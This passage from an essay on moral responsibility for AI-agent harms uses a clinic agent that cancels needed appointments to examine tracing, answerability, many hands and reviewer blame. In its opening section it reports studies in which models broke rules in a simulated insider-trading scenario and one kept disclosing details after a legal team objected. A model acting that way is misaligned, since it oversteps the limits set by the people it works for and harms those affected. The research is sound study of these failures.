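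Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave short moral stories to six language models and to members of the public. Both groups had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs. On 12 stories from earlier research, no model did worse than the public at any task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. But published stories make those features easier to find, because they leave out distracting details and use words like "steal" and "lie". The researchers therefore prepared 12 new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and three of the six models did worse than the public at finding them. The gap was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it implies that judges would prefer the model's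 list to the human one about 41 times in 100. This is a modest deficit, and the comparison favoured the humans, because the researchers had picked the best of several human answers to each story. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

Those models are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones on 1,000 stories, with and without distractions such as an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. The models listed the relevant features of each story, and software scored how similar in meaning two lists from the same model were. Lists for unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same story with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but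 apparently not what the list was about. This is encouraging, but a model could consistently list the wrong features, and the researchers warn against inferring competence in practice from these results.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the anecdotes, gives some reason to take that warning seriously. It reports that distractors of this sort can shift models' moral judgements by over 30%. Irrelevant details may affect a model's decision even when it can identify what matters.

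*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) defends the models against another pessimistic result. In an earlier test, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make, and leading models' free-form answers earned only about 70% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. In 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. But a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2%, which suggests that the task mainly tests knowledge of what people tend to consider relevant. A model could pick that up from its training text. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

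None of this tests what a model does when it is in charge of something. *Position* (2026), a critique of moral tests for AI, cites a review by Snoswell and colleagues, who found that existing tests do not check whether a model's reasoning supports its decision. Libert and colleagues measured decisions rather than reasoning, placing nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model was a support agent that could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who had earlier declined one because of her budget. The researchers raised the price in five steps, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. They also wrote five versions of the scenario that differed only in wording, and ran every combination 100 times.

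Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as we would expect if it responds to the relevant reason. But wording also affected decisions, and it shouldn't have. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model made a decision by more than 50 percentage points at some level of severity in at least one scenario, and the largest shift was 99 points. In a different scenario, Claude Sonnet put so much weight on openness that it kept giving a customer specific details after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors.

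The scenarios were deliberately hard, with two defensible options, so some wavering is forgivable. Each tested only one scripted decision, and Libert and colleagues didn't test people, whose answers also depend on how a question is phrased. The results therefore don't prove that models fall below the human standard. They do make it difficult to say that a model chose an option because of the customer's interests when a paraphrase would have reversed the choice. The researchers leave open whether these systems have a settled policy obscured by noise or no policy at all, which bears on whether they have aims of their own. Tests like these can't establish whether a model is conscious or can suffer, because a system that feels nothing could in principle pass all of them and many conscious people would fail some.

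### If the agent is partly responsible

Even if the clinic's agent met enough of the conditions to be partly to blame for the missed relapse, the people involved would not automatically be less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that the parties divide. If two nurses ignore the same alarm, neither is less at fault because the other ignored it too. A negligent director remains at fault after a court fines the company. Any fault of the clinic's or the developer's would be just as great as if the agent were only a tool.

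Part of what looks like the agent's character may also come from settings that somebody chose. Libert and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek V3.1 through a simulated insider-trading scenario while varying its "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Whoever sets the temperature of the clinic's agent helps determine how it behaves.

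Some survey respondents blame the AI itself, and a clinic might welcome that. But the patient would gain little, because the agent has no money to compensate her and will not behave better unless a person changes it.

An agent that can be responsible could reduce the clinic's blame by giving the clinic more reason to rely on it. A manager who gives a job to a reliable colleague is usually less to blame when he blunders, because his record, his conscience and his wish to keep his job entitled her to rely on him. The agent has no job to lose and, as far as anyone can show, no conscience, so the clinic could point only to the agent's record. If that record was good enough, the clinic could reasonably rely on the agent whether or not the agent can be blamed.

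## When makers, deployers and users must answer for the agent

Nobody at the developer or the clinic chose to cancel 40 needed appointments. People at both may still have to answer for the cancellations because of something they did wrong earlier, and some philosophers think they must answer even if they did nothing wrong.

### Earlier fault

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot control his car when it hits a cyclist. We still blame him if he set off knowing he could barely keep his eyes open. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who fails the control or epistemic condition when the harm happens can still be to blame for it if he met both conditions earlier, when he did something wrong that led to it.

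With an AI agent, the earlier fault can be a careless design, a skipped test, a hasty decision to deploy or a bad instruction. Baum and colleagues sort such faults by who could have avoided them. The principal is at fault if her instructions leave out something her role requires her to protect, or if she neglects to read the record of what the agent has been doing. The company that supplies the agent must answer if the agent cannot take in or does not follow reasonable instructions, or if nobody can understand its records.

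In the clinic, responsibility depends heavily on how the standing task was worded. A patient in follow-up care may see the same doctor three times in two months, so the agent needed an instruction not to treat such bookings as duplicates. The clinic may well be at fault if it never gave that instruction, but if it did and the agent failed to follow it, the fault is more likely to be the developer's. The employee who typed the instruction, and who is therefore the agent's user, may have worded it badly. But if she had no training and nobody checked her wording, we can trace the fault to whoever gave her the job.

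An earlier fault makes someone to blame for a later harm only if the fault led to the harm. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped a test of how the agent reads foreign date formats. If date formats had nothing to do with the cancellations, skipping the test doesn't make the developer to blame for them. A skipped test that might have exposed the error is harder to judge. The developer could find out whether it would have done so by running it now on the same version of the agent. The patient can't run the test, so if she has to prove the fault before anyone will talk to her, it may never be discovered.

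### Many hands

Often there is no single serious fault. Say a tester at the developer noticed that the agent sometimes confused recurring appointments, and filed the problem as minor. A salesman told the clinic that the agent would suit any practice. The clinic's manager assumed that somebody had tried it on follow-up appointments. Each was slightly at fault, and none had all the facts.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and it also made it hard to place the blame for the Therac-25 overdoses. The New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE) warns that looking for a single culprit may hide the failings of a whole system and make a scapegoat of one person. But even without a single culprit, the tester, the salesman and the manager can each be to blame for their own part, and an executive may be to blame for never making it anyone's job to put the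 facts together.

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to accountability in computing. She followed the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it by acting faultily. Nissenbaum counted people as accountable when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She feared that nobody would step forward for harms involving computers, either because they were genuinely puzzled or because they preferred not to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, revisited the four barriers for machine learning.

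When a system passes through many hands, it is hard to tell who caused a harm. Calling errors "bugs" obscures the fact that somebody was at fault, because developers can then dismiss them as unavoidable. Blaming the computer draws attention away from the people who could answer for the harm. Finally, software companies have ownership without liability. They own what they sell but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service, so even a company plainly at fault may not have to answer.

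The patient could meet all four in one afternoon. The receptionist tells her that the system cancelled her appointment. The manager refers her to the developer, whose support desk refers her back to the clinic. The support desk also tells her that every AI model makes mistakes and that the contract excludes liability for them. None of these replies shows that nobody is responsible. Any scheduling software will make some mistakes, but a developer that knows this has a reason to make it difficult for the software to cancel 40 appointments at once.

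To weaken the barriers, Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's account with one from the political scientist Mark Bovens. For Bovens, accountability is a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify what she did, and a forum, which can question and judge her and perhaps impose sanctions. We then have to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. An organisation can designate someone as accountable because she is in charge, understands the system or can afford to pay, even if she didn't cause the harm. If the clinic designates its director, the patient at least knows whom to ask, though the designation doesn't show that the director did anything wrong.

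### Answering without fault

Suppose now that everyone took proper care. On Nissenbaum's account nobody is to blame, so there is nothing for anyone to step forward and answer for. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people may owe an answer anyway. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- She caused the harm or contributed to it (the causation clause).
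- She had a duty to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause).

Kiener calls this answerability strict because neither clause requires fault. He presents the two clauses as sufficient and leaves open whether people can become answerable in other ways.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who used it to discuss a peculiar kind of regret. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener uses the case to consider what the driver owes the child's parents. The driver caused the death, and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people, so the parents can demand an answer from him and he must give one. He might say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this even if they already know he was careful.

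Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner to defend the idea that someone who did everything right can still owe something. Gardner says that when we fail to do what we have a reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A mother who had good reason to take her children to the beach today, but didn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise.

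Kiener applies this to the driver, whose precautions failed to prevent the death. He argues that the next best thing is for the driver to answer the parents, which acknowledges that they are entitled to ask and assures them that he meant no harm. In Kiener's view, the driver must not dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would injure the parents further by treating their loss as unimportant. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do, though he says this is not a knockdown argument.

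Gardner's claim may not apply to the driver, because Gardner was discussing reasons that we fail to conform to, and the driver seems to have conformed to his. He did conform if it was a reason to drive carefully, but not if it was a reason to keep people alive. The second reading seems closer to the truth, since the point of driving carefully is to avoid killing people. But a critic could also say that the driver should speak to the parents because it would be unkind not to, an explanation that doesn't depend on his being responsible. Kiener could reply that a passer-by who saw the accident might also owe the parents kindness, but they could ask her only for a report of what happened, whereas they can ask the driver to justify what he did.

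David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, for example because it makes sense for her to review how she makes decisions and change something. A faultless driver has nothing to change. Shoemaker also argues that an answerable person must have had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she was doing, and that she had none if the harm was unforeseeable. According to Baum and colleagues, Kiener replies in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) that there was an earlier opportunity. The driver could take precautions against hitting people in general, and by taking them he was already responding to the reasons against hitting this child.

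Shoemaker could answer that the driver used the earlier opportunity well, so the parents can sensibly ask only whether he did. But in practice that question may be all Kiener needs. The patient doesn't know whether the developer and the clinic took care, and if they are answerable, she can ask them without first finding evidence of negligence. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on a similar device in criminal law, the reverse burden of proof, which requires a defendant to prove a point in his own defence.

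An answerable person can still escape blame by showing that she took care. Under strict liability, a court can convict a defendant or make him pay even if he was careful. Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay compensation when someone is strictly answerable.

Kiener's clauses fit both organisations in the clinic case. Each contributed to the cancellations. The developer had a duty to guard against its software deleting valid bookings, and the clinic had a duty to make sure patients did not lose care they needed. The obligation clause also limits what they must answer for. If the patient had spent her free morning skiing and broken a leg, the cancellation would have contributed to the injury, but neither organisation had a duty to guard against skiing accidents.

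One complication is that the developer and the clinic are institutions, not people. Baum and colleagues restrict their version of the theory to a single human principal and say it would need further work to cover an institution. Kiener applies his to individuals by assigning duties according to their jobs: engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual cases, users must keep within the system's limits, and executives must not let commercial goals crowd out safety. The patient doesn't know who did which job, so in practice someone senior will have to speak for the rest.

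### Full responsibility for more than one party

The clinic's responsibility does not reduce the developer's, because one party's wrongdoing neither excuses nor justifies another's. Likewise, blaming the agent would not leave less blame for the clinic. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided, following Michael Zimmerman, who distinguished being fully responsible from being solely responsible.

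Kiener illustrates this with two assassins who shoot the same man at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him on its own. On the pie model, each assassin is responsible for half a death and could reduce his share by recruiting a third assassin. It is far more plausible that each is fully responsible for killing the man.

In most accidents involving AI, no single contribution would have been enough to cause the accident. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases a person's responsibility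 is proportionate to their causal contribution.

Kiener accepts this principle, but it doesn't determine how responsible Carol and Dan are, because theories of causation differ on how to measure a contribution. If causing something means transferring energy to it, a second pair of assassins whose bullets are fatal only together would each contribute less than the first pair, because neither bullet could have killed anyone alone. If it means making a difference to whether something happens, they would each contribute more, because the victim would have lived if either had missed. Kiener thinks a person is either answerable or not, whatever the size of her contribution, though a larger one may strengthen her duty to answer and make it fair to ask her first.

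The clinic resembles the second pair, since the appointments would have survived without the developer's software or without the clinic's decision to use it. The developer therefore cannot avoid answering for the cancellations by citing the clinic's role. Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's calendar had its own clean-up program, which would have deleted the same bookings that night. Because the agent deleted them first, the calendar company did not actually contribute to the cancellations, so on Kiener's view it owes the patient no answer for them.

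Compensation is more like a pie, which may be why the pie model is tempting. If the patient's loss is £5,000, each pound the developer pays reduces what she needs from the clinic by a pound. But one party's explanation doesn't replace the other's. Even if the developer tells her how it tested the agent, she still needs the clinic to tell her why it let the agent cancel follow-ups at all.

### Too many people to ask

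If everyone who contributed must answer, then engineers, testers, designers, regulators, consultants and users may all owe an explanation for a single accident. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance and thinks it presents a dilemma, because in practice we cannot hold all these people answerable, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Baum and colleagues are less worried, because they think we only need to decide what order to ask our questions in.

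They seem right about the clinic. The patient can ask the clinic first, because it owes her care, and the clinic can question the developer. This is hardly unjust to the clinic, which so far only has to explain itself. Kiener's dilemma is more serious inside the developer's company, where dozens of people may have worked on the agent. The patient cannot interview them all, and if the company picks a junior engineer to answer her questions, he has good reason to complain.

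### Taking responsibility by declaration

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggested that volunteers could solve Sparrow's problem about autonomous weapons. They accept that it would be unfair to blame the programmers and pointless to blame the robot. But before anyone deploys the robots, a senior commander could agree to take the blame, and the punishment, for whatever they do. Having volunteered, the commander would have less reason to complain about being blamed. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility and would make it a condition of high office, which the commander accepts in exchange for the prestige of the job.

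They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for what her officers do even if no clear chain of causes connects her to it. The arrangement resembles scapegoating in that it links a person to an act by agreement rather than evidence, but Champagne and Tonkens think consent makes it fair. They also expect it to discourage recklessness, since a commander who might face punishment will want to know how the robots behave. If nobody is willing to sign, they argue, the army should not use the robots.

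Kiener objects that nobody can become blameworthy by signing something. Whether the commander is to blame depends only on whether she was careless. The comparison with the captain seems to support him. When a captain resigns over a mistake she could not have prevented, we don't usually think she did anything wrong, though we may respect her for being willing to answer for her crew.

Champagne and Tonkens could appeal to punishment instead, because the law sometimes punishes people who were not at fault. But it mostly does so for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas they have war crimes in mind. Kiener adds that the arrangement would be fairer if the commander were free to refuse responsibility while keeping her job. But the more freely she can refuse, the less we can rely on the arrangement to close the responsibility gap.

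He proposes that people take on answerability instead, and thinks they can do so before or after the harm. He compares this to making a promise. If I promise to help a friend move house, I give him a claim on me, and he can hold me to it or release me. Likewise, someone who takes responsibility for a harm gives the victim a claim to an explanation and perhaps an apology. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this, because an offer from a stranger would be meaningless or even insulting. Sometimes they ought to do it, particularly if the harm was serious and nobody else can. An employer could also make it a condition of a job, which is easier to justify than requiring employees to accept blame, because explaining oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment.

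A common objection is that people cannot become responsible just by saying that they are. Kiener can reply by appealing to strict answerability. If he is right about the lorry driver, the person who steps forward was already answerable, and by stepping forward she lets others hold her answerable without unfairly singling her out. The clinic's director could write to the patient that she will answer for what happened, and then find out from the developer how the agent matched the bookings. Her letter would not release anyone else, so the developer would still be to blame if it had been careless.

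### Where the arguments disagree

These arguments mostly agree when someone was plainly careless. To see where they disagree, suppose that the developer hid the agent's error rate from the clinic, that the clinic took every reasonable precaution, and that the director had signed a blank check. If we trace the harm to earlier fault, we blame the developer. If we go by the blank check, we blame the director for a risk that the developer hid from her. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that her signature doesn't count because she did not give informed consent. But then her responsibility depends on who deceived whom, which is a question about fault. On Kiener's view both must answer to the patient, but only the director can justify what she did, which seems the right result.

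If the clinic agreed in its contract with the developer to accept all responsibility for the agent, that may settle which company pays, but a careless developer is still to blame.

If nobody was careless, neither tracing nor Nissenbaum's account identifies anyone who must answer to the patient. On Kiener's account, she can demand an answer from the developer and the clinic, although she has no grounds to blame either. She could also demand one from the clerk, who approved the cancellations and had a duty to prevent such mistakes. Whether the clerk deserves blame depends on what the clerk could have found out and done about the mistake.

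## What a reviewer must know and control to share responsibility

The clerk's approval was the last human step before 40 patients lost their appointments. She could be responsible for taking part in the cancellations, or for failing to stop the agent when stopping it was her job. A reviewer can be responsible on one of these grounds without the other.

### Joining in and failing to prevent

Some bank vaults open only when two managers turn their keys together. The manager who turns the second key takes part in opening the vault, even if it was her colleague's idea. Likewise, the clerk takes part in every cancellation, because no batch of bookings leaves the clinic's calendar until she clicks "approve". But what a person joins in depends on what she thinks she is doing. If the manager thinks they are opening the vault for an auditor when her colleague is actually a thief, she joins in opening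 the vault but not in the theft. The clerk helped cancel a batch of bookings that she thought were duplicates. Whether she is to blame for depriving patients of care depends on what she knew, or should have known, about those bookings.

People can also be to blame for standing by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing mentions a person who sees somebody drowning and refuses to help. A lifeguard who did this would be more to blame than a passer-by, because it is the lifeguard's job to watch the water. The clerk likewise had the job of watching for the agent's mistakes.

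The entry also describes how the American cruiser Vincennes, which carried an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers. The cruiser had identified the airliner as an attacking military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified it correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought Aegis gave its crew information that they themselves lacked. The captains took no part in the attack, so if they bear any responsibility for the deaths, it is because they could have objected.

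Small changes to the clinic's software would separate the two grounds. If the agent's cancellations went through after an hour unless the clerk objected, and she did nothing, she wouldn't have taken part in the harm, though she might have failed to prevent it. If the software would cancel the bookings whatever she clicked, she couldn't prevent the harm, but she would still take part in it by clicking "approve".

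The clerk is probably about as much to blame for harm whether the software needs her click to proceed or proceeds unless she objects, since she has the same log, the same time to read it and the same duty either way. Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and they might blame her more if she clicked. But a click also assures other people that she has checked. If a doctor would have looked through the cancelled follow-ups, but doesn't because the clerk has signed for them, her signing without checking leaves the patients worse off than no review at all.

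### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They define moral responsibility by the first three conditions alone, so an effective reviewer is also morally responsible. Responsibility here covers good work as well as failures, so a reviewer who meets those three conditions and does her job well deserves some credit.

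Causal power means that the reviewer can make a difference to the risk. Someone who works beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who oversees software for assessing university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report the problem. A person who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option is still real. The clerk meets this condition if the bookings stay in the calendar when she refuses a batch. She fails it if the agent resubmits every refused batch until somebody approves it, or if her manager always overrules her. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't blame me* that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices so that reviewers seem to have a say.

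Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. Sometimes she needs expertise, as when a doctor recognises a wrong diagnosis that a novice would accept. The clerk needs to know that follow-up patients often have several similar bookings, which might otherwise look like mistakes. She also needs a log that lets her tell what each booking is for.

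Plenty of information is not enough. One operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine testified that it gave so many cryptic error messages, most irrelevant to patient safety, that she had become used to them. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can take this ability away. So can boredom, if the job is so uneventful that a normal person couldn't help letting her mind wander. A reviewer who hits a stop button in a split second still counts as controlling herself. The clerk may fail this condition if she has to read 600 nearly identical lines without a break, but not if she was distracted because she was watching a film. A threat to her job is harder to classify. She can still refuse a batch,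 but she would risk her job by doing so, which is at least a mitigating circumstance.

A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Less sinister conflicts are more common. If the clerk must write a report each time she refuses a batch but not when she approves one, she may start to approve batches she doubts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, although designers may be unable to stop ill-intentioned people from reviewing badly. The clinic therefore has some influence over this condition too.

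A reviewer who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control through no fault of her own usually has an excuse, but lacking only fitting intentions is no excuse. If the clerk could have stopped the cancellations, saw that patients needed the appointments and was wide awake, but approved the batch because she wanted to go home, she was an ineffective reviewer and is plainly to blame.

More probably, the log didn't show her which bookings were real. Then she lacked epistemic access and has an excuse for missing the 40 follow-ups. But if she knew she couldn't tell which were real, she could have told her manager that her approvals meant nothing, and she is to blame if she kept signing without saying so. How much she is to blame depends partly on whether anyone would have listened.

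### Whether approval relieves anyone else

Sterz and colleagues' definition allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. If the clerk and the clinic's director each had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to missed follow-ups, both were responsible. The clerk's approval cannot change what the director knew and could have done when she decided to use the agent. It also cannot change the clinic's answerability. Baum and colleagues base answerability on the principal's earlier opportunity to take precautions, and the clinic had that opportunity before the clerk saw the batch.

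Review can reduce the clinic's blame indirectly. A clinic that trains its clerk, gives her an informative log and enough time, and acts on her refusals has taken a serious precaution. If she then approves batches without reading them and hides the fact, the clinic may have done everything it should have, and its defence is the care it took. If the clinic gives her only 30 seconds and a list of labels, it has taken hardly any care, and her signature doesn't improve its defence. The signature may even make things worse for the clinic, because if the records show that she approves every batch within ten seconds, the clinic has evidence that nobody is checking and must either act on it or explain why it didn't.

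In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) observe that designers often keep a person in the loop to deal with unexpected events even when that person may be unable to deal with them. Such people can become "moral crumple zones", who bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This is often unfair to them, and it also leads people to overlook whoever designed the job.

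The developer can reasonably rely on its customers' reviewers to catch the agent's mistakes only if a person could detect the likely mistakes from the log the developer designed.

### How decisive the approval was

Some researchers have tried to measure how much a person contributed to an outcome. On the simplest account of causation, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This account has a problem when an outcome has more causes than it needed. If Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote was necessary, yet it would be strange to say that nobody's vote helped him win.

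*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures a person's responsibility by how many other things would have had to be different before their act became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), or 0 if the act wasn't a cause at all. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's six supporters was already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

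The clerk's degree of responsibility for the cancellations is 1, because the appointments would have stayed in the calendar if she had refused the batch. Suppose a colleague reviews the same batch and both approve it. If either could have blocked it alone, each has a degree of 1. If it takes two vetoes to block the batch, each has a degree of 1/2, because one reviewer's refusal would have made a difference only if the other had also refused. In general, when every reviewer approves and it takes v vetoes to block the batch, each has a degree of 1/v.

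These degrees can add up to more than 1. When either clerk could have blocked the batch, each has a degree of 1, and so do the developer and the clinic, since there would have been no agent without them. This fits Kiener's view that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. But he would reject the result of the two-veto rule. By the same formula, his two assassins, who each fire a bullet that would be fatal on its own, have a degree of only 1/2 each, and a third assassin would lower this to 1/3. Similarly, if the clinic appointed ten reviewers and blocked a batch only when all ten refused it, each reviewer's degree would fall to 1/10, but a reviewer who approved a batch she knew was wrong would hardly be less to blame.

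Chockler and Halpern recognise the difficulty, noting that in American law one wrongdoer's responsibility for an injury does not decrease just because another wrongdoer also caused it. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They also deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, though they accept that moral judgement seems to need both.

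### What the reviewer believed

Chockler and Halpern distinguish a person's degree of responsibility from her degree of blame, which depends on what she believed before she acted. To calculate her degree of blame, we multiply her degree of responsibility in each situation she considers possible by the probability she gives that situation, and add up the results. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

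The clerk's approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss if the batch contains follow-ups that patients need, and 0 if it doesn't, because patients then lose nothing they need. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the batch contains such follow-ups, her degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If she thinks the chance is 60%, her degree of blame is 0.6. Under the two-veto rule, it is only 0.3 at the same 60% if she is sure that her colleague will approve the batch too.

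It seems right that 0.6 is much higher than 0.02, because approving a batch that is probably wrong is much worse than approving one despite a slight doubt. But blame also depends on why someone took the risk. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian may have a degree of blame well below 0.02 by this measure. We still blame him severely, because he had no good reason to take the risk. A surgeon who takes a 20% risk of paralysing a consenting patient to save her life has a far higher degree of blame by the same measure, but may deserve no blame at all.

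In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) measure blame by how much more likely the harm was, given what a person did, than if she had done something else. They reduce this figure if the alternative would have required a greater sacrifice from her. In their example, Tom was certain to die unless Bob gave up his own life, which was certain to save Tom, but we don't usually blame Bob for doing nothing.

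The degree of blameworthiness relative to an alternative is d × (N − c)/N, where d is the increase in the probability of harm and c is the extra cost of the alternative. N is a number larger than the cost of any available option, and the larger it is, the less the costs count. Suppose the clerk puts the probability of harm at 60%, refusing the batch would remove the risk, and N is 100. If refusing would mean an awkward phone call, with a cost of 5 units, her blameworthiness is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If she would probably lose her job, with a cost of 80 units, it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The units are invented, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how much the cost should count is somewhat subjective. Still, the formula shows why it matters how the clinic treats a clerk who refuses batches.

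Accounting for cost doesn't solve the problem of the drunk driver. A high cost can lower a person's number, but a trivial cost can't raise it above the increase in risk, so the driver's number is still tiny even though he could have taken a taxi. The number also doesn't depend on how bad the outcome would be, so a 2% risk of a missed relapse counts the same as a 2% risk of a missed eye test.

### The reviewer who avoids reading

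The clerk has some control over what she believes, because she can choose whether to open the log. Suppose she has heard that the same agent deleted real appointments at another practice. She thinks there is a 2% chance that a batch contains follow-ups, and she could find out by reading the log. But if she found any, she would have to refuse the batch and argue with her manager, so she leaves the log closed. When she then approves the batch, her degree of blame is only 0.02 because she refused to look.

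Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar problem. A doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger is well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high relative to what he would have believed after checking. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so the important moral decision is which set to use.

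For the clerk, the natural choice is what she would have believed if she had done her job. If reading the log would have raised her suspicion to 60%, her degree of blame is 0.6, whether or not she opened it. If the log contained only names, dates and labels, reading it would have left her suspicion at 2%, so her failure to read it made no difference to this batch.

Chockler and Halpern note that some legal theories also consider what a person believes after the event. Judging the clerk by those later beliefs would be unfair, because once the patient has relapsed, everyone at the clinic knows that the batch was wrong, and relative to that knowledge even a careful clerk has a degree of blame close to 1.

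We can also judge the clerk's habit rather than a single approval. If each batch independently has a 2% chance of containing follow-ups, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 batches contains some. A clerk who decides never to open the log takes that larger risk, even though each approval looks harmless on its own.

Avoiding the log on purpose is worse than neglecting it. Zimmerman and Rosen would often excuse a clerk who skips it because she is tired and doesn't think of the patients, since she doesn't know that she is doing wrong. A clerk who keeps the log closed so that she won't find any follow-ups can hardly claim that excuse, because she knows that she is evading her duty. She may not be quite as bad as a clerk who reads the log, sees the follow-ups and approves the batch anyway, since she may sincerely hope that there are none, but that hope counts less in her favor the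 more strongly she suspects that there are some.

Taken literally, Sterz and colleagues' definition would excuse the clerk, because it requires sufficient knowledge for responsibility and she lacks it. A better definition would require that the reviewer either has the knowledge or could reasonably be expected to get it. "Epistemic access" is a good name for this broader condition, since the clerk had access to the log and could have opened it with one click.

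Organisations can also avoid knowledge. A director who suspects that the agent makes mistakes might appoint a clerk to approve its work and never ask how many batches the clerk refuses. If the director does this so that she can later cite the clerk's signature, she is evading her duty just as the clerk did, and her evasion affects many more patients.

### How much the machine leaves undecided

Chockler and Halpern's measure applies in hindsight to one known set of actions. Douer and Meyer object that this is of little use to designers, who want to know in advance how much a person will contribute on average when chance is involved. Their ResQu model calculates this using information theory, which measures uncertainty as entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

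For a machine that classifies things and leaves the decision to a person, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is the final decision. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the classification. The score is the share of the uncertainty that remains. It is 0 if we can always predict the decision from the classification, and 1 if the classification doesn't help us predict it at all.

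Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is, so she relies on it more as it improves. If she and the designers want the same things, her score falls below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from non-targets, and is close to 0 once the machine is more than three times as good. Ignoring timing, the score is the same whether the weapon waits for her authorisation or fires unless she aborts. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a person in the loop, in the name of "meaningful human control", can be misleading and futile.

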